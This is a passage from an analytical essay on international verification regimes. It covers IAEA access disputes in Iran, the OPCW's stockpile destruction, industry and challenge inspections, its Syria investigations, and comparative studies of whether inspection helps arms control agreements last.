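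Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. Their reports did not prevent President Trump from withdrawing the United States in 2018, arguing that the deal was too short and too narrow. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and removed monitoring cameras in 2022.

### Access after the June 2025 strikes

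The Board's finding of 12 June 2025 concerned uranium traces that inspectors had detected at undeclared sites and that Iran had not adequately explained. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran suspended cooperation later that month under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

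The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the strikes. At 60% enrichment, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. In July 2025, the agency reminded Iran that its goal was to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month (IAEA, 2025). The agency has now not seen the stock for nearly 18 months.

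A partial return of inspectors would leave many ambiguities. For example, if they found 90% of the uranium, about 44 kg would remain unaccounted for. That is slightly more than one significant quantity, and nobody could tell whether it was buried under rubble or hidden.

In September 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo, and inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites. The agreement did not last. In a note published by Mehr News, Iran's mission in Vienna blames European governments for this, which backed a critical Board resolution in November. In February 2026 the agency stopped all its field work in Iran, and on 28 February the United States and Israel began a wider war.

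The United States and Iran reached a ceasefire in April and on 18 June signed a memorandum that named the agency as supervisor of the nuclear terms. Within a week they disagreed about what it meant. Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites under the interim arrangement, while Tehran said they could do so only after a final agreement, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). The 60-day period for reaching that agreement ended on 17 August without one, as Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports.

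On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against. Both have a veto there, so the Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely. The Board followed the same procedure in 2006, but the major powers agreed on that referral, and sanctions followed.

As of early December 2026, inspectors still have no access to the bombed sites. Their only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The agency also wants to see a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. It had planned to inspect that plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and still does not know its exact location, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful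 activity*.

Iran says that its safeguards agreement contains no rules for wartime and that the sites are unsafe to visit. Western governments say no technical obstacle prevents visits, and the European Union maintains that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. The legal case against Iran looks stronger, but the security concern is real, because the United States keeps threatening further attacks. It is hard to see how another kind of inspectorate would have done better, since Iran would have been very unlikely to admit American officers during a war with the United States.

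### Intelligence from member states

The agency has no spies, so tips about secret sites often come from governments. Its statute encourages members to share helpful information. In 1993, American photographs supported the agency's request to visit North Korea's waste sites. Before then, the agency had hardly ever used a member's intelligence so openly against another member.

The agency has to check the information governments give it, because they can be wrong or dishonest. In 2003 it showed that letters about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. From 2005 it studied documents, supplied at first by the United States, that described Iranian research on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them fabrications and complained that it could not see the originals, which the suppliers withheld to protect their sources. The agency looked for confirmation in its own work and in material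 from more than ten governments. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until 2003.

Tips used only to direct inspectors to a site, as Ifft suggests, can lead them to evidence they collect themselves. In 2018 Israel took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Inspectors followed up Israeli information, took samples at several undeclared sites and found traces of processed uranium. Iran could dismiss the documents as Israeli inventions, but it had more trouble explaining the traces. They were the basis of the Board's finding in June 2025.

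Governments also decide what to withhold. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007, and the agency received the American and Israeli evidence only in April 2008. By then Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building. Inspectors found uranium particles there but could no longer examine the suspected reactor.

Russia and some developing countries have objected that a few Western governments can steer the agency. The dispute intensified in the early 2010s, when the agency expanded its use of a method that bases inspection plans on everything it knows about a state, instead of applying the same schedule to every similar plant. The agency replied that the method gave it no new powers. The method did leave the agency's legal rights unchanged, but it gives staff more discretion, and states with capable intelligence services have more opportunities to influence how staff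 use that discretion.

According to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, Iran accuses Grossi of passing sensitive details of its facilities to the United States and Israel, and argues that inspections during the war would help the two countries choose targets. The argument about targets does not depend on the accusation, which may be false. Inspectors mainly want to know where the enriched uranium is, and an air force would want to know that too. Even if no inspector leaked anything, the agency would report its findings to a Board on which the United States has a seat.

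## The operating record of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, places the same obligations on all 193 members, unlike the NPT, which gives five nuclear-weapon states a privileged status. Any member that had chemical weapons had to declare them and destroy them under inspection. OPCW inspectors have therefore worked at military sites in the United States and Russia. They also visit private chemical plants, most of which have never been involved with weapons.

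### Destroying declared stockpiles

Eight states declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to the World Federation of United Nations Associations' *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Russia and the United States held more than 90% of the total.

Inspectors first checked each store against the state's declaration and sealed or tagged the contents. While a destruction plant was running, a team stayed on site around the clock. The inspectors counted the munitions going in, watched the process on camera and sampled the agent to confirm that it matched the declaration.

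Destroying the declared stockpiles took much longer than the negotiators had planned. The convention allowed ten years, plus an extension of up to five, which set a final deadline of April 2012. Chayes cites figures showing that by February 2006 the members had destroyed only 13,049 of the 71,332 tonnes declared by then, or 18%. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, as the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) records. The other members required extra reports from both countries but did not penalise them.

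International inspectors can evidently work inside the weapons sites of major powers, which the IAEA's record under the NPT could not show. But both governments had already decided they no longer needed these weapons, so they had little reason to obstruct the inspectors.

The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody used a Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin, against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility. If Britain is right, the inspectors correctly confirmed the destruction of everything Russia had declared, but the declaration was incomplete. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq before 1991.

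### A ban defined by purpose

Many chemicals that can kill people also have ordinary uses. Factories use phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, to make plastics, and waterworks use chlorine to disinfect drinking water. Banning every chemical that could serve as a weapon would have closed much of the chemical industry, and banning only a fixed list would have missed any poison not on it.

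The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, policing or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also fit that purpose. A defence laboratory may keep a few grams of sarin to test gas masks, but it could not justify ten tonnes. Each country may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals in total, across all permitted purposes.

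Two recent cases show how the convention's definition of a chemical weapon works. In February 2026 five European governments told the OPCW that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine. This toxin was first found in a South American frog and studied as a possible painkiller, and it is not on the convention's lists. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. The second case is CS, a tear gas that police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. The OPCW found it in battlefield samples from Ukraine, where its presence was evidence of a violation.

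A purpose is much harder to inspect than a substance. An inspector can measure how much phosgene a factory makes but cannot see what the owner plans to do with it. The convention therefore adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to the general ban. The schedules determine which sites states must declare and inspectors visit, but they do not limit what counts as a weapon.

Members can update the schedules, but only slowly. They added the Novichok agents in 2019, the year after the Salisbury attack and more than two decades after a Russian chemist disclosed the programme. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, but before 2019 inspectors had no specific reason under the schedules to look for one.

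### Routine inspections of private plants

The first schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use. The second covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and the third covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. A further category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

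| Category | Examples | Plants open to routine inspection | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | The few sites allowed to make them for permitted purposes | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas | Those above a limit that depends on the chemical, such as 10 tonnes a year for thiodiglycol | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Those making more than 200 tonnes a year | 10 |
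| Other organic chemicals | Formaldehyde, urea | Those making more than 200 tonnes a year | 130 |

The OPCW reports that the 200 inspections in 2025 took place in 39 countries. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and can stay for up to four days. For plants in the two categories below Schedule 2, they give five days' notice and normally stay for one day. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

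States have declared more than 4,000 plants in the last category. With 130 inspections a year, an average plant could expect a visit about once every 30 years. Inspectors don't choose plants entirely at random, so one with flexible equipment should expect a visit sooner, but most owners could reasonably assume they won't be inspected in any given year. The inspections probably deter a large company, which has a lot to lose from being caught even once, more than they deter a government that controls what the plant declares.

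Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) urges it to keep to 241. The OPCW has warned that travel costs and poor security in some countries may prevent it from completing even the 2026 plan.

The OPCW's budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). The verification budget is roughly a quarter of what the IAEA spends on safeguards. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors to cover chemical plants, old munitions and investigations in war zones. Thirty-two members were behind on their dues in November 2025, and late payments that year forced the organisation to take €3 million from its reserves.

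### What companies accepted

Chemical companies agreed to let foreign inspectors into their plants, even though the production methods and customer lists there can be very valuable. Chayes notes that their US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, gave the negotiators technical advice and supported ratification.

American chemical companies had commercial reasons to support the convention. It bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the companies' trade association estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Companies also wanted to distance themselves from poison gas. They knew roughly what they were agreeing to because they had helped develop the inspection rules, including through trial inspections at real plants.

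The rules protect trade secrets at several stages. For many plants, the OPCW and the host government conclude a facility agreement that sets in advance where inspectors will go and how they will work. Some countries have written these limits into national law. An Australian act, for example, requires inspections to be consistent with the facility agreement and has a separate section on managed access (Australian Government, 1994).

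Chemical analysis could reveal much more than a tour of the plant, so the OPCW has a technical form of managed access. Inspectors can run their instruments in a "blinded" mode, in which software compares a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and displays only the matches. If the sample contains a new drug and no banned agent, the inspectors learn only that it contains no banned agent. They normally analyse routine samples at the plant, which also prevents anyone else from obtaining the material.

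The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, a 2004 research paper, reports that the OPCW carefully guards the raw data its inspectors collect. But its offices are a target for spies. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had tried to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked next door. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails. An instrument that never records secret information protects it better than a promise of confidentiality does, because there is no record to steal.

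The drug industry was less willing, and lobbied against the biological weapons protocol because it feared losing trade secrets. The biologist Matthew Meselson told Chayes that the danger was smaller than it seemed, because the protocol would have exempted research facilities and patents usually protect a drug by the time it is in production. But drug companies had more to lose than most chemical companies, and there was no trade ban to give them a reason to want the protocol.

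### A challenge inspection from request to report

Routine inspections cover declared sites. For any other place, the convention gives each member the right to request a challenge inspection of another member. A member with doubts should first try to resolve them by consultation, if possible. It can ask the other state for an explanation, which is due within ten days, or ask the Executive Council to obtain one, but it can request an inspection without waiting for the answer.

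| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Start | The requesting state sends the Council and the Director-General the location and the information behind its suspicion |
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General notifies the state under suspicion |
| Within 12 hours after arrival in the country | That state starts recording all vehicles that leave the site |
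| Within 36 hours after arrival | It brings the inspectors to the edge of the site |
| Within 108 hours after arrival | It lets them in, under managed access |
| Up to 84 hours | The inspection itself, unless both sides agree to extend it |
| Within 30 days of the end | The inspectors submit their final report, and all members receive it |

The Council has 41 members (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Stopping an inspection requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote to let it proceed. The accuser and the accused cannot take part. If both have seats, only 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them do not vote against it. The Council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention.

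Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accusing state can propose an observer to accompany the inspection team. The accused state may refuse the observer, but the report will record the refusal. The accused state may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means. The Council also reviews whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection. If so, that state may have to pay part of the cost.

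The timetable allows up to five days between the first warning and the inspectors' entry. A government could remove a few dozen shells in that time, but the inspectors would have a record of the vehicles. Cleaning up every trace would be harder. In Syria in 2025, samples from decayed barrels that had been buried still contained a chemical warfare agent.

### Why nobody has used it

The Arms Control Association paper noted in 2004 that nobody had yet requested a challenge inspection, and none has taken place since.

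The United States has formally accused Russia, Iran, Syria and Myanmar of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet it has never requested a challenge inspection of any of them.

The risks to the accuser are probably a large part of the explanation. The accusing state has to reveal some of its intelligence in the request. If inspectors find nothing, because the intelligence was wrong or the weapons have gone, the accused state can present the report as proof of innocence. It can also retaliate with a request of its own. A government that makes its accusation only in a national report avoids these risks.

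States have also obtained evidence without confronting another state. After the Salisbury attack, Britain invited the OPCW to take samples there, and the results confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Ukraine has hosted three such technical assistance visits. These visits need only the victim's consent when the evidence is on the victim's territory, but they can't find a secret stockpile in the attacker's country, which is what challenge inspections are for.

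Each year without a request for a challenge inspection probably makes the first request harder, because the government making it would be doing something no government has done before. Under the INF Treaty, both sides made short-notice visits so often that one more had little political significance. This is one reason some proposals for AI inspections include automatic triggers.

The right to request a challenge inspection may still deter some violations, since a government cannot be sure that its rivals will never use it, but it is impossible to tell how often this has happened. Nine of the 21 mechanisms with international inspectors in the Uppsala data are challenge procedures, so much of what distinguishes those inspectors on paper may have had little use in practice.

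In March 2026, after reports of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, the Director-General told the Council that OPCW staff had no authority to act on their own initiative. The states concerned had so far only discussed the matter under Article IX, which also provides for challenge inspections.

### The American conditions

The United States was one of the strongest supporters of intrusive inspections during the negotiations, but in 1997 its Senate made ratification subject to the 28 conditions that Jesse Helms had demanded. Chayes regards the conditions as, in effect, reservations, which the convention does not allow.

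No state had used its right to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds when she wrote in 2006, and none has since, because no state has requested a challenge inspection. The right may still discourage requests. If the United States demanded access to a Russian laboratory, Russia could demand access to an American one, and the original demand would look hypocritical if the United States refused.

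Chayes says the United States' ban on taking samples out of the country was causing a major problem. When the OPCW investigates a suspected attack, it divides the samples and sends them to at least two approved laboratories, so that no single government controls the result. A sample that cannot leave the United States has to be analysed with portable equipment or in an American laboratory. Other governments would have less reason to trust the result, even if it were accurate. A further condition narrowed the range of industries that had to make declarations.

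According to Chayes, American officials also submitted reports late and argued with inspectors over tagging and weighing munitions, and Russia and South Korea then behaved similarly. This is evidence that obstruction spread, but it does not show that the two countries copied the conditions themselves, and they may have had their own reasons to resist inspectors. Chayes thought American cooperation had improved considerably by 2006.

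### Syria under Assad

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. They killed at least 1,144 people by one count and as many as 1,466 by another, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September, and the Security Council made the plan binding two weeks later.

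The OPCW thought it should lead the operation, with the United Nations handling transport and security, but the UN also wanted to lead. They settled on a joint mission whose coordinator reported to both. Uzumcu (2024), who was the OPCW's Director-General during the mission, recalled in a speech that more than 30 countries and the European Union paid into a trust fund for it.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Foreign ships took the chemicals out of the country by mid-2014, during a civil war, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors later verified that all 27 facilities had been destroyed. Syria could no longer use the chemicals it had declared, though it may have hidden others.

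Syria's declaration was incomplete, however. From 2014 an OPCW team questioned Syrian officials about gaps and contradictions in it. The team identified 26 issues and has resolved seven. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

Chemical attacks in Syria also continued. The OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but the mission had no mandate to identify who had used them. The Security Council therefore set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW in 2015. The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. In October and November 2017, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate three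 times, and the investigation ended.

Governments that wanted investigators to keep identifying those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria turned to the conference of all OPCW members, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW that task. Its Investigation and Identification Team began work without access to Syria because the government refused to admit it, HSToday reported. By January 2026 the team had issued five reports on seven attacks. The latest concerns a cylinder that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people.

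The team's first report, on three attacks in March 2017, led to the only serious penalty in the OPCW's history. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites involved in those attacks. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's voting rights and some other privileges. Syria was the first member to receive such a sanction, according to AP (2026).

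The members moved the decision to a body without a veto, which let the investigation continue and produce findings that Russia could not block. But the OPCW had no penalty that mattered much to a government fighting for its survival. Syria kept refusing to complete its declaration until Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024.

No member requested a challenge inspection in those years. Members needed one less in Syria than elsewhere, because a special Council decision of 2013 already let them point inspectors to suspicious sites there. The inspectors struggled to get honest answers and safe access, and another formal right would probably not have given them either.

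### Syria since 2025

Syria's new government invited the OPCW back, and OPCW teams started visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations under Assad. The OPCW now has information on more than 100 others, and it had visited just over 20 of them by May 2026. At that pace, visiting the remaining 80 or so would take nearly five more years.

Syria's government has also handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents and let inspectors interview scientists from the old programme. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. Syria's representative said there were more than 70, along with ingredients for sarin, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The OPCW had refused for more than a decade to accept the old declaration as complete, and these finds confirmed that it was incomplete.

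Syria amended its declaration in June. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first munitions destroyed under OPCW supervision in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, but some of the weapons in the destruction programme were types that Assad's forces had used. The American deputy ambassador to the UN linked them to the attacks on Ghouta and Khan Sheikhoun, according to News' *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (2026). In November a team found what appears to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, as Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

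Even a willing government can lose control of evidence. In August 2025 former weapons experts reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo to the OPCW. The OPCW asked the authorities to keep the cylinders in place, but both sides agreed to postpone the inspectors' visit until it was safe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said somebody had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders, and the army opened an investigation. People who did not know what the cylinders were may have sold them for scrap, but the inspectors can no longer establish what was in them.

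War has also interrupted the work. OPCW staff left Syria in March 2026 because of threats in the region and resumed deployments only after security improved. Syria says that Israeli air strikes have repeatedly forced it to cancel visits. Funding is another weakness, because the OPCW pays for the Syrian mission mainly from voluntary contributions.

On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights. The original decision had required Syria to complete every measure first, and as of late May it had completed none. But the conference had changed the rule in November 2025 to let the Council take progress into account. Restoring the rights was a political judgement that the new government deserved encouragement, and it was defensible because the people who had hidden the weapons were no longer in charge.

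Russia remains hostile to the investigation. In September its UN ambassador accused the OPCW of dragging out the case to incriminate Assad's government and said Russia had "reasonable doubts" about the findings (The National, 2026). The discovery of bombs at undeclared sites makes that position harder to defend.

The OPCW's power to identify attackers still applies only to Syria, and extending it to another country requires a decision by the member states. In November 2026 Britain asked them to support an OPCW investigation of who is responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Ukraine has published its own investigation blaming Russia, but many governments may find an accusation by a country at war less convincing than one by the OPCW.

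### The seven-year limit on staff

OPCW inspectors and other professional staff can normally serve for no more than seven years, because the member states did not want the organisation to offer lifetime careers. Regular turnover gives more countries a chance to fill posts, brings in people with recent industry experience, and makes it harder for a permanent group of officials to build up power. It may also protect independence, since nobody has to please a government for 20 years to keep a job, though an inspector who will soon need work at home still has a reason to avoid offending the government there.

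With about 100 inspectors, the limit means that at least 14 leave in an average year. If they leave at an even rate, the average inspector has at most three and a half years of experience. Each replacement has to learn the equipment, the legal rules and how to work in protective clothing before being much use on a difficult mission. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 53 inspectors trained for a total of 984 days, or about 19 days each. Some of this training would be necessary under any staffing rule, but high turnover adds to it.

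The loss is greatest for skills that people can no longer learn elsewhere. An industrial chemist can arrive already knowing how a pesticide plant works, but hardly anyone outside a few armies knows how to recognise a corroded sarin bomb. Now that the declared stockpiles are gone, new inspectors have fewer chances to learn. Some chances remain in China, where Japanese forces abandoned chemical munitions during the Second World War, but these are also disappearing. By January 2026 Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items under OPCW supervision.

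The tenure limit also hurts long investigations. An inspector who started on the Syrian declaration in 2014 would normally have had to leave by 2021, at least four years before the new government handed over its boxes of documents in early 2026. Written records can preserve what a Syrian official said in an interview, but they are a poor substitute for an inspector who was there and remembers which questions he avoided. The OPCW can hire former inspectors as consultants or make exceptions for scarce skills. A longer limit for the few people who know old munitions or a particular country would be simpler and would leave the rest of the rotation in place.

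## Whether international inspection makes agreements last

The IAEA and the OPCW have both exposed violations, and governments have defied both. Neither agency's record shows whether international inspectors make an agreement last longer or work better than it would without them. Answering that requires comparing agreements, which few researchers have tried to do.

### Nineteen European agreements

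*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) compares 19 agreements since 1919 that limited conventional forces in Europe, such as tanks, warships, fortifications and troop deployments. The set includes the INF Treaty because its ban also covered missiles with conventional warheads.

Lippert measured delegation with nine variables, each worth up to one point. Eight cover whether the body managing the agreement can change its mandate, make decisions without the parties, employ independent staff, judge compliance, enforce the terms, draw on substantial resources, monitor the parties and inspect sites. The ninth covers whether outside states sign the agreement or help carry it out. The INF and CFE treaties score only 0.25 each because national teams did the inspections. The 1999 agreement that ended the Kosovo war has the highest score, 7.

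An agreement counts as a full success if it is still in force or lasted until the rivalry ended. It counts as a failure if it collapsed within ten years because the parties went to war over the issue it covered. Most of the rest are partial successes. This coding gives nine full successes, six partial successes and four failures.

The overall link between delegation and success is weak, with delegation accounting for about 12% of the variation in outcomes (r² = 0.12). Lippert calls 0.12 the correlation coefficient in the conclusion, but the coefficient is about 0.35. With only 19 cases, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 15% of the time.

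Some individual features look more promising. Lippert reports that seven of the nine full successes involved an international organisation, and the scores can be used to make the same comparison for outside states and inspections.

| Feature of the agreement | Full successes with it | Full successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside states take part | 8 of 9 | 1 of 10 |
| An international organisation is substantially involved | 7 of 10 | 2 of 9 |
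| The managing body inspects on site | 5 of 8 | 4 of 11 |

If these features made no difference, chance alone would produce a lead at least this large about once in 1,000 tries for outside states, once in 20 for international organisations and once in four for inspections. Inspections, the feature closest to international inspection, therefore have the weakest support. Without the points for outside states, r² for the whole score falls to 0.06.

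Lippert suggests that outside states make cheating more damaging diplomatically, because a violator breaks its word to them as well as to its rival. That is plausible, but three of the eight successful agreements that included outside states, those on Svalbard, the Åland Islands and the Turkish Straits, were not mainly between rivals. These three agreements had no inspectors and perhaps did not need any.

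The eight agreements with on-site inspection are also a mixed group. In the three that followed the world wars and the Kosovo war, the victors ran the inspecting body. Two more, the Western European Union's of 1954 and the Belfast Agreement of 1998, were between former rivals. Only the other three had an outside body inspecting current rivals: the 1996 limits on weapons in the Balkans, the 2008 peace plan for Georgia, and the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 on eastern Ukraine. Lippert codes the first two of these three as successes.

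Minsk was the main failure of high delegation. It scored 6.5 for delegation, the same as the Georgian plan, and in both cases Russia was in conflict with a neighbour while international monitors watched. The monitors in Ukraine had some freedom to adjust their mandate, and did so after Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 was shot down, but Russia still launched its full invasion in 2022. Dropping Minsk would raise r² to 0.27, but Lippert rightly keeps it, because a poor fit is no reason to discard a case.

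Lippert assigned both the delegation scores and the success scores, and some of the success scores could easily have been different. The Georgian plan counts as a full success after 16 years, with the territorial dispute unresolved, while the INF Treaty counts as a partial one after 31. The agreements that disarmed the Axis powers after the Second World War also count as partial, though Lippert acknowledges that they succeeded if the aim was to stop those countries from attacking the Allies again. Recoding them as a full success raises r² to 0.18.

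How the cases are grouped matters about as much. Lippert treats the peace treaties after the First World War as one case. Counting the treaties with Austria, Bulgaria, Germany and Hungary separately, with the same scores, lowers r² to 0.07. Splitting the London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 raises it to 0.16. The link stays weak under all these changes, which is some evidence that it really is weak.

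A related study, *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert 2024), looked for combinations of conditions associated with success or failure in 22 agreements. Agreements between great-power rivals tended to fail when they delegated nothing. But the results did not support the expectation that delegation, combined with other conditions, leads to success. Delegation might therefore help great powers avoid one route to failure without being enough to make an agreement last.

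### Strict verification and short lives

Miars and colleagues rated how intensive verification is on a scale from 0 to 100, using six variables. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0. Automatic triggers for inspections and coverage of the phases of a weapon's life each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and provisions on national technical means have lower weights, because the team regards them as institutional arrangements that do not directly verify anything.

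The team chose these weights, and its online tool lets users change them to see how the ranking changes. A user who considers neutral inspectors essential could raise the weight on independence, which would favour treaties with such inspectors. The score also depends on how a treaty is drafted, because the number of mechanisms carries a heavy weight.

| Agreement | Score | Who inspects | What became of it |
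|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | American and Russian teams | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.84 | American and Russian teams | Expired in February 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | American and Russian teams, until 2001 | Ended in 2019 |
| 2015 Iran deal | 48.82 | The IAEA | The United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 | National flight crews | In force without the United States and Russia |
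| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | No standing body | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | National observers | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | Any party | In force |

The three treaties with the strictest verification on this measure are all bilateral treaties between Washington and Moscow, so that verification did not come from international inspectors. Miars and colleagues attribute the strictness to political symmetry, since both sides had the same reasons to demand strict checks and the same ability to insist on them.

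Strict verification did not keep the treaties in force either. The four agreements with the highest scores have ended or broken down, while the other four in the table are still in force. These eight are the leaders and outliers that the team chose to discuss from a set of 31. The pattern would be likely even if strict verification did no harm, because states demand strict checks when they fear each other and the weapons matter, and those agreements are the most likely to come under strain.

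Survival is also a poor measure of success. The Biological Weapons Convention remained in force while the Soviet Union, a founding party, ran a huge secret weapons programme. In a master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, Budlong (2021) found that agreements without verification tended to last longer, but warned that longevity does not imply compliance. Budlong suggests there may be an ideal level of verification. The association may also arise because easy agreements last and need little checking.

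Comparing lifespans also favours treaties with many members. If each party has a 1% chance of leaving each year, a bilateral treaty has a 55% chance of lasting 30 years. A treaty with 190 parties would probably lose about 50 of them in that time but remain in force. The NPT continued after North Korea left, whereas the INF Treaty ended when the United States withdrew. The long lives of the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention are therefore weak evidence that their inspectorates preserved them.

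### How the INF Treaty and New START ended

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as scheduled. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, note that ten years of inspections after the missiles were gone had seemed long enough at the time. More than a decade after the inspections ended, the United States announced that Russia had violated the treaty with a cruise missile, whose range Moscow said was within the rules. By then neither side had the right to inspect the other, and international inspectors would have had no right to inspect either if their mandate had expired on the same date.

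New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He still promised to respect the treaty's limits.

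A neutral inspectorate might not have avoided that objection, even though it was literally about American inspectors. Iran's refusal to let the IAEA into its bombed sites suggests that a government at war, or close to it, may not care much about an inspector's nationality.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not commit. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, a senior American official, said a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate, citing China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons. Better inspections would not have resolved either complaint.

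China has consistently refused to join three-way talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Inspections under both treaties had stopped years before the treaties ended, so at least one important part of the arms control system was no longer working. The Strategist's *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation* argues that arms control broke down because states chose to withdraw and that the system itself still worked, which is therefore only partly right.

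### Accuracy in Iraq

Inspectors can also be right about the facts and still fail to prevent a war, as happened in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered UNSCOM to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and the IAEA to deal with its nuclear programme. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing them. Koch and colleagues consider the bombing counterproductive.

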